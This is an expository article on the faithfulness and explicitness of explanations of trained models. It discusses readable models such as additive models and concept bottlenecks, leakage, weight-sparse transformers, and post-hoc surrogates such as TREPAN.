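# Faithfulness and explicitness in explanations of trained models: reconstructing a model or approximating it

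## What it means for an explanation to be faithful and to be explicit

A trained model is a program made by machine learning. Developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the program's outputs are mostly right. People who depend on a model, such as a doctor reading a risk score or an applicant whom a bank has turned down, often want to know why it gave a particular output. Explanations differ in two qualities. Faithfulness is the degree to which the logic in an explanation is the logic the model uses. Explicitness is the degree to which the intended reader can understand the explanation directly. A complete printout of the model's numbers is entirely faithful, but the reader can understand almost none of it directly. It is also easy to write a clear sentence whose logic has little in common with the model's.

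### Why nobody can simply read a large model

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights (numbers tuned in training), adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer's numbers are the network's output, such as a risk score or a probability for each possible next word.

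An example small enough to read comes from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The network has two units and computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. For the input −3 the units give 0 and 3, so the output is 3. For the input 5 they give 5 and 0. The network computes the absolute value of its input, and anyone who follows the arithmetic can see that it does so for every number.

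Anyone who has a large network's file can look up every weight and record every activation, but there are too many for a person to work through. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a strict standard under which a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in reasonable time. One of the research models examined in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) was trained to have mostly zero weights, in the hope of making its workings more compact. It still has 3.7 million nonzero weights. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about six weeks to use each of them once. Commercial language models carry out billions of such steps for every word they write.

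After the six weeks, that person would also have an answer but no reason for it. According to Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), a network works by a series of transformations distributed over many units, so a single weight seldom corresponds to a step that a person would recognise. Someone has to produce a shorter account of what the arithmetic does before anyone can ask whether that account is right.

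### A scheme with three parts

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, keep apart three things that everyday talk of "explanation" runs together. The first is L, the learned algorithm. It comes out of training on records R, each of which holds values for a list of features F, and on the targets T that the algorithm should predict. Their sample record is {35, 160, 70}: an age in years, a height in centimetres and a weight in kilograms. Then there is the interpretation I, a function that takes L, the records, the features and the targets and returns a representation of L's logic. Last comes E, the understanding of L that a human user reaches by way of I. They write this as

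E = I(L(R × F, T)).

The formula is less exact than it looks. No reader appears on the right-hand side, yet Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to come away from the same I with different values of E. (Most other authors use "explanation" for the thing the reader receives, which in this scheme is I. That usage is the more convenient one.)

In this scheme, faithfulness is how similar the logic of I is to the logic of L, regardless of who reads the explanation. Explicitness is how readily a particular reader can understand I, and it does not depend on L. An explanation with both qualities is transparent, meaning that its logic is readily understandable and is also the logic of L. A justification gives the user a reason to accept L's decision but needs neither quality, since it requires no connection between I and L.

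Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the risk of a heart attack from age, weight and blood pressure. If the model is a decision tree with five yes-or-no questions, the tree is itself a transparent explanation. If the model is a neural network, a printout of the weights is faithful but useless to the doctor. The line "high risk, mainly because of blood pressure" is explicit, but it is faithful only if blood pressure mainly determined the score. A paragraph on why cardiologists worry about such patients might persuade the doctor that the score is correct, but it is a justification, because someone could write it without examining the model.

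Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, similarly distinguish faithfulness from "plausibility", which means how convincing an explanation is to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would go with the correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

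Faithfulness and explicitness therefore need different tests. A researcher can test whether an explanation is explicit by giving it to its intended readers and seeing whether they understand it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these readers cannot judge whether it is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Rosenfeld and Richardson took the word "explicitness" from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who asked three things of any explanation in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*: explicitness, faithfulness and stability (similar inputs should get similar explanations). For explicitness, they asked whether explanations are "immediate and understandable". Using a model that recognises handwritten digits, they compared heat maps over individual pixels with an explanation based on a handful of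 learned concepts, such as diagonal strokes, each illustrated with sample images. They measured faithfulness and stability numerically but assessed explicitness only by inspection. Their notion of faithfulness was narrower than the later one. It covered whether the features that an explanation marks as important really are important to the prediction, but not what the model does with them.

### Built-in and post-hoc, global and local

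Explanations also differ in where they come from. A built-in explanation comes from the model itself, which its designers gave a readable form. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate analysis after training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that a post-hoc explanation may be the only option for an already trained model.

The boundary between the two labels is not sharp. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, discuss a very large decision tree. Every question in it is visible, but nobody can grasp the whole, so a program may have to extract the few rules that matter for a given patient. A separate procedure produces these rules after training, yet they are exactly true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore put more weight on the source of an explanation than on its timing. Rules extracted from the model's own structure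 are certain to be true of it, while an account based on a separate model may not be. A truthful explanation can still be partial. "With an income 2,000 higher, the bank would have approved this loan" may be correct but imply nothing about the next applicant.

That sentence about the loan is a local explanation, which covers a single input or a small region around it. A global explanation covers all inputs. This distinction is independent of the previous one. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar past cases, has a readable form, but each new case has its own set of neighbours, so Rosenfeld and Richardson class the model's built-in explanations as local. Readers may be tempted to apply local explanations beyond the inputs they cover. A saliency map, for example, is an image that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and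 Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

### Six routes to an interpretation

Rosenfeld and Richardson sort the methods available in 2019 into six categories and place each category on a chart of faithfulness against explicitness.

| Route | Example | Faithfulness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent algorithm | A small decision tree | High | High, but falls as the model grows |
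| Feature selection or analysis | Cutting nearly 200 input features to 3 before training | High alongside a transparent algorithm, lower alone | Can be very high |
| Post-hoc tool for the whole model | A decision tree that imitates a neural network | Lower | Very high |
| Post-hoc tool for one outcome | A simple formula that holds near one input | Lower | Very high |
| Post-hoc visualisation | A saliency map | Low | Low for ordinary users |
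| Post-hoc prototypes | Similar past cases | Low | Higher than for visualisations |

They offer the chart "only as a guideline" because implementations within a route vary so much, and it is not based on measurements. In the same paper, they write that no accepted measures of faithfulness or explicitness exist and ask what scale one would use. More numerical measures of faithfulness have appeared since, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three well-known ones can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

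There is some reason to doubt the low position of visualisation on the chart. Rosenfeld and Richardson use that category for both saliency maps and studies of which inputs activate which units in a network, and they rate the unit studies as more faithful. Those studies are the closest thing on the chart to current attempts to analyse the parts of networks, so the chart is not a good basis for judging such attempts.

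Rosenfeld and Richardson write that post-hoc methods create the interpretation I by a process independent of the logic within L. At best, I matches the actual and complete logic of L, "albeit found differently", and is a reverse-engineered version of it. Training produces that logic by adjusting weights on examples, while the analyst works it out another way, perhaps by feeding inputs to the finished model and fitting rules to its outputs. The difference does no harm if the two logics match. But because the processes are independent, nothing guarantees a match, and Rosenfeld and Richardson do not say here how anyone would know.

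### Same outputs, different steps

Part of the difficulty is that "the same logic" can mean two things. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat "fidelity" as just another word for faithfulness, and so do Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, whose survey found the field's terms in general disorder. Jacovi and Goldberg give fidelity a narrower sense that is worth keeping. It applies to explanations that can themselves produce outputs, and it is a score for how well they mimic the model. If f is the model, g the explanation and D a stated set of inputs, then for yes-or-no decisions

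fidelity = (number of inputs x in D for which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in D).

A short list of rules that agrees with the hospital's network on 96 of 100 patients has a fidelity of 0.96 on those patients. This figure does not measure agreement on other patients or show how the network computes its scores.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger condition that the steps in the explanation match the steps by which the model computes its outputs. Olah illustrates the difference with sorting, which many procedures can do with identical results. Take the list 3, 4, 1, 2. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, giving 1, 4, 3, 2, then does the same for second place, giving 1, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort goes along the list and puts each number in its place among those before it. The 4 stays put, the 1 moves to the front, giving 1, 3, 4, 2, and the 2 moves in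 behind it, giving 1, 2, 3, 4. An explanation that described one procedure as the other would have a fidelity of 1 on every list, but it would give wrong answers about the process. On 100 numbers already in order, insertion sort needs 99 comparisons and selection sort needs 4,950. Stopping the two procedures halfway through a jumbled list would also usually leave different lists in memory.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Small changes in the training settings or starting weights could produce networks with qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums. This counts against the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature and described without defending.

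An explanation with poor fidelity cannot be fully faithful to a model's mechanism, because two procedures with exactly the same steps must give the same outputs. But high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, since different steps can also give the same outputs. For circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that researchers credit with a given task, Wu and colleagues describe agreement in input and output as necessary for agreement in algorithm, but only a crude proxy for it. Agreement on a single input is an even cruder proxy, since two very different functions can give the same output for one input.

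Olah worries about transcoders, readable substitutes that researchers train to reproduce what one layer of a network does. A substitute could use a different mechanism that closely matches the layer on familiar inputs but diverges from it on unfamiliar ones. Checking intermediate results leaves fewer ways for this to happen. Olah observes that if two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program.

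Current definitions still use both meanings. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as accuracy about the model's underlying reasoning process, and adds that researchers have to judge faithfulness by proxies because they cannot observe that process directly. This needs a small correction for neural networks, because researchers can inspect the arithmetic exactly but cannot directly observe which description of it counts as the reasoning.

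Both kinds of faithfulness come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" because, they argue, an interpretation approximates the model and so loses information. They ask for a graded notion that would let people call an explanation faithful enough for a given use. Their view seems right for any account shorter than the model itself.

### True of the model, false of the world

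An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead about the world, even when the model's predictions are right. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model predicting the probability of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The likely reason is that these patients had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a correct statement about the model, and the pattern did exist in the records. But it would be dangerous to read it as a statement about what asthma does to people with pneumonia, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withhold the care that had produced the pattern. A doctor might well have preferred an explanation that left asthma out, but that explanation would have been less faithful and would have hidden the flaw.

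Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, generalise the point to scientists who hope to learn about nature by explaining a model of it. Checking reliability means comparing the model's predictions with outcomes in the world, and checking faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. They argue that even perfect results on both checks would not show whether the model produces its predictions in the same way that nature produces the outcomes. A detailed account of a network's internal steps is more informative than a list of important features, but it is still information about the network. Claims about the world need other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory.

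Researchers fall into three camps on how to get explanations that are both faithful and explicit. Some, of whom Cynthia Rudin is the best known, hold that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, so that the model itself is the explanation. Others would keep whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its outputs, though this loses some faithfulness. The third camp, working in what Thompson and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability, wants to recover the network's own procedure from its weights and activations and restate it in language people can understand.

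## The case for explanations built into the model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the black box does.

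If an explanation of a black box agreed with it on every input, a court or a hospital could use the explanation alone. An explanation that agrees only 90% of the time, for example, is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge who cannot tell whether it is right about a particular defendant has little reason to trust it or the model behind it. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models.

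That conclusion also requires readable models to be accurate enough. Rudin holds that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being mistyped, only about 27% of questionnaires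 (0.99^130) contain no error.

Rudin therefore suggests that regulators prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong somewhere?

Rudin's argument begins with the claim that "Explanations must be wrong," which is too strong if taken literally. The two-unit network in Olah's note has a perfect explanation, which is that it computes absolute values. This explanation could replace the network, as Rudin says a perfect explanation should, and she would then count the original network as interpretable. So either a whole model has a readable equivalent that people can use instead, or every readable surrogate for it errs on some input. But someone may have to train and analyse the black box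 to discover the readable equivalent. Rudin doesn't object to that, since she accepts black boxes as tools for exploring data.

The argument has less force against accounts that never try to replace the model. "The bank would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been 2,000 higher" can be exactly true, even though it isn't enough to decide other applications. The few rules that a program extracts from a huge decision tree for a single patient can also be exact without replacing the tree. Rudin objects that partial accounts leave out too much. She shows two heat maps for one photograph, one marking the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and the two look essentially the same. The maps may correctly show which part of the image the network uses, but they don't show how the network uses it.

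The 10% figure is also less troubling than it sounds, because a user can run the surrogate and the model on the same case and see whether their outputs differ. But this check can't show whether the two agree for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except insofar as race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. If so, a rule that mentions race could reproduce the scores fairly well even though COMPAS doesn't use that rule. This seems a better argument for readable models than the claim that surrogates must err, because it applies even when all the outputs match.

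### How to read an additive model

A generalized additive model is a readable model that can still follow complicated patterns. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Many versions also include terms for a few chosen pairs of features. With k features, a baseline b and a set P of chosen pairs, the score is

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j), summed over the pairs (i, j) in P.

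Training determines the curves, usually with a penalty on jagged ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability p.

Take the hospital that estimates the risk of a heart attack from age, weight and blood pressure. The numbers here are invented. A doctor looks up one patient's values on the curves:

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
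| Baseline | | −3.0 |
| Age | 62 years | +0.9 |
| Weight | 84 kg | +0.2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 165 | +0.8 |
| Age and blood pressure as a pair | 62 and 165 | +0.3 |
| Score s | | −0.8 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.8), or about 31%. If treatment lowered the pressure to 130, and the curves gave +0.1 for that value and 0 for the pair, the score would be −1.8 and the predicted risk about 14%. The doctor has carried out the model's whole calculation, and the table is a faithful explanation of it.

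It also shows that "high risk, mainly because of blood pressure" would be a poor summary, because blood pressure adds 0.8 by itself, age adds 0.9, and the pair term belongs to both. In the pneumonia case, where a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, an additive model would have shown a negative number beside "asthma", and a doctor could have noticed it and removed the term.

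### What readable models cost in accuracy

The evidence is strongest for tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the three most common measures of performance. Networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or columns, though this advantage narrowed over time. However, the comparisons were not very demanding for the additive models. Where the papers reported a network's depth, 70% had a single hidden layer, and the median dataset had only 1,400 rows and 7 predictors.

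Boosted trees are harder to beat. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the sum is too long to read. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which fits additive models with pair terms. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and EBM 0.9080, a difference few users would notice.

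A larger comparison is less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public leaderboard on 51 datasets, picked by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, with a standard random forest (an average of many decision trees) set at 1,000 points. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a competing model, reprints the standings as of October 2026. They include several tabular foundation models, networks that developers train in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one without further training.

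| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 13 datasets with numerical outcomes | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM (additive with pairs) | 1,254 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 33.8% |

On these ratings, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on about 98%. EBM does worst by comparison when predicting a number, such as a price, rather than a category.

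Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. *TabTune* (2025), which predates the strongest models on the 2026 leaderboard, reports that foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. For a hospital that screens 10,000 people, accuracy 3 points lower would mean 300 more wrong predictions. So Rudin's claim about structured data holds up well against the methods she had in mind, but it is weaker against the best current ones.

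The leaderboard covers only data for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, but real patients and borrowers change over time. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with pair terms that ranked 11th of 29 methods on numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on each of two kinds of classification, over 300 datasets in all. They then withheld a whole region of the data from training and tested the model there. R², the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, fell less for the additive model than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, and on average by 0.25 less. The result is encouraging, but the model uses every pair of features, so with 20 features someone would have 190 pair surfaces to inspect.

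*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an objection to Rudin from Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Her proposed rule is compatible with this, since it forbids a black box only where a readable model does as well. Where the black box is more accurate, Rudin replies that accuracy on a fixed dataset doesn't capture all the benefits of a readable model. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. This evidence comes from one project, and a controlled comparison would be useful. Under the weaker rule, organisations would publish the accuracy of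 readable methods, so a hospital could at least see how much accuracy it would lose by using one.

None of this carries over directly to images and text. A doctor learns nothing about a tumour from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision. Developers who want readable models for such data usually use a neural network for most of the computation and make part of it readable.

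### A readable form that nobody can read

A decision tree with thousands of rules is entirely faithful and about as explicit as a telephone directory. *No silver bullet* argues that even supposedly interpretable models, decision trees among them, need explaining, and points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition. For her, a model is interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone, and for tables this usually means keeping it small. She would build the size of the model into training, so that the program looks for the model with the lowest value of

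(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of conditions).

If λ, the penalty per condition, is 0.01, each added condition must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A tree with 5 conditions and 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, whereas a tree with 200 conditions and 10% error scores 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.10. Rudin says that older methods, which add conditions one at a time, may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. Finding the best small model can take an enormous amount of computation, but CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

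Additive models have a similar problem. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair surfaces learned by EBM and similar programs have such irregular contours that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject. He restricts each surface to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the restricted model was nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pair terms and as accurate as those without pair terms. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a related fault in their own model, whose surfaces sometimes had steep features where there were no data, which a reader could easily mistake for discoveries.

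A readable form seems to make explicitness possible but not guarantee it. The developer still has to limit the number of terms and the shape of each one, which may reduce accuracy.

### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain attention layers, through which each position in a text collects information from other positions. The layer gives position i a weight a_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

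output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_nv_n,

where v_i is the information that position i offers. It was natural to present the weights as an explanation, since they are part of the calculation and look like a ranking of the words.

Attention weights are part of the model's actual computation, but people read too much into them, because the output depends on the weights and the values together. Suppose a small model that rates film reviews gives the words in "the dreadful film" weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0, −2 and 0. The output is −0.6, all of it from "dreadful", yet a heat map of the weights would highlight "the". In a deep network, earlier layers have already moved information between positions, so the value at "film" may be mostly about "dreadful". Rudin's nearly identical pictures for the husky and the flute were attention maps.

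### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model makes its last step readable. A network first turns the image x into scores for named concepts c, such as "has wings" or "young", and a simple formula then computes the label y from those scores:

x → c → y.

Training uses the correct concepts as well as the correct labels. If the formula is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each concept contributed and correct a concept the network got wrong.

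A concept's score can encode information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for the correct class, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Suppose the network gives young people a score of 0.95 when the team's name is in the picture and 0.85 when it is not. A reader sees "young" in both cases, but the difference of 0.10 can affect the formula's result. Leakage does not reduce accuracy, so ordinary testing does not reveal it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. They propose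 penalizing this extra information.

One measure compares the information that a predicted concept ĉ carries about the label with the information in the true concept c*. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives it as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c*, y)] ÷ H(y)),

where I is the information that two quantities share and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. On this scale, 0.05 means that the concept score carries extra information amounting to 5% of that uncertainty.

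*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a leakage measure of this kind to four designs, training each once and averaging the scores over concepts. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052. Two more elaborate designs leaked about twice as much. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts did not need to carry extra information. A low leakage score therefore means little without a check that the prediction goes through the concepts.

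Another test scrambles the concepts so that their names no longer mean anything. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test among others and found strong leakage in an existing design whose last step uses continuous scores, but no sign of leakage in the design the paper introduces.

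With leakage, the weighted sum still gives the right contribution for the score labelled "young", but the label is inaccurate because the score also carries information about the team's name. A user who corrects the score from "young" to "old" may erase that information without knowing it.

### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

A more ambitious approach is to make the inside of the network readable. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while limiting the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened the limit during training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero. Each unit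 could then exchange information with only a few others, so the network had less room to spread one concept over many units.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction quality.

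The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (single units or channels) and 9 edges (single nonzero weights), and a person can follow every step. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One signals that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

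Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges in simplified form, decides whether a list of numbers in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention layer averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later layer checks whether the average is high enough. The attention layer gives nearly equal weight to every position, so a heat map of its weights would be almost blank, even though this layer does the counting. The researchers predicted from this account that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and their test confirmed it.

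The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contained units that served several functions. Only the circuits are readable, not the whole model with its millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to match the most capable models and suggest aiming for the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

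*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the idea that sparsity changes how the network organises its computation, as well as removing parts of it.

### Larger language models with a readable last step

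Other developers accept an opaque interior and make the output readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Their software first sorted topics from millions of documents into a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with them. The model passes its final activations through a layer of these concepts before it chooses a word. Its score for a candidate word y is

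score(y) = (sum of the contributions of all concepts) + residual(y),

where the residual is whatever the concepts do not account for. If the concepts contribute 2.4 to a score of 3.0, for instance, the residual is 0.6, and the explanation covers 80% of the score. This is an additive model again, except that a large opaque network now supplies the features.

The developers trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer caused a small loss of capability, which did not grow with scale, while concept predictions became more accurate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The penalty is thus far smaller than for weight-sparse transformers, but users also learn much less. They can see which concepts added to the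 score for a word, but not how the network detected those concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether the residual should contain information about the named concepts. Steerling's training discourages this, to keep the model from bypassing the concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) trained small language models of several such designs and argues that this restriction wastes capacity. Its own design lets the residual reuse concept information but isolates the residual from the readable part, and it performed better than the Steerling-like model. The paper also says that a change to a concept should have the same effect on the full model as on its readable part. Otherwise, the residual might compensate when a user turns a concept down.

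*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) does something similar for tables. It replaces the last layer of a tabular foundation model with a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data, so a prediction might be 40% one past patient's outcome, 25% another's, and so on. The resulting models performed on a par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. The user can check the average, but an opaque network still determines which patients count as similar. Where users want a list of similar cases as the explanation, such designs may close much of the accuracy gap on tables.

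### What the design guarantees

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions for a built-in explanation. The quantities the explanation names must take part in the model's computation. It must correctly predict what happens when someone changes one of them. Training must have prepared the model for that kind of change. Each name must accurately describe its quantity, and the named quantities must account for a large enough share of the output.

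An additive last step satisfies the first two by construction. If "age" contributes 0.9 to the score, removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 0.9. No surrogate has this guarantee about the model it imitates. The guarantee covers only the readable part of the model, which is all of a small additive model but only the last step of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that their entire model is understandable to people.

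The other conditions need evidence. Leakage tests provide evidence about whether the names are accurate, and the size of the residual shows how much the explanation leaves out. An additive model of tabular data needs less of this evidence because its features already have names and it has no residual, but someone still has to check whether its curves extend into regions without data. Someone also has to test whether the intended readers understand the explanation.

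Retraining can also change a faithful explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations for the same case. Age and blood pressure tend to rise together, so one training run may assign most of the risk to the age curve and another may assign it to blood pressure, with almost identical predictions. Each table of contributions would still describe its model exactly. A hospital that wants to tell patients which of the two matters more should fit the model several times and check whether the answer stays the same.

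## The case for approximating the model after training

A hospital that already runs a neural network, or needs one to read scans, can't simply switch to a readable model, but it can keep the network and fit a surrogate to it. Fitting the surrogate doesn't change the network, so its predictions stay as accurate as they were. Most surrogate methods run the model without looking at its weights, so the same program can explain a neural network, a set of boosted trees or a type of model invented later.

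The developer first collects inputs, real or invented, and runs the model on each. An ordinary learning program then fits a surrogate (a small tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum) to predict the model's outputs, treating them as the correct answers. Finally, the developer runs both the surrogate and the model on fresh inputs and measures the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often the two agree. The inputs have to be fresh because a surrogate can match the model on the cases it learned from and still fail to match it on others.

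Approximating a trained model is easier in one respect than learning from medical records, because records are scarce, while the model can quickly label as many invented patients as needed.

### A tree that imitates a whole network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this advantage in TREPAN, a program that produces a decision tree from a trained network. An ordinary tree-learning program divides the training cases at each question, so it has only a few cases for choosing the questions near the bottom. In the published tests, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. When too few real cases matched the earlier answers, it generated more and labelled them with the network. It draws each feature separately, according to how common the values are in the training data. This ignores how features go together, so some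 of the generated cases may be nearly impossible in reality.

TREPAN extends the tree where a new question could raise fidelity the most. For each unfinished branch n, it estimates

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, has a priority of 0.04. A branch that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, has a priority of 0.05 and comes first. The questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", so one question can do the work of several. TREPAN closes a branch when it is nearly certain that almost all inputs there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether at a size the user sets, which was 15 questions in the tests.

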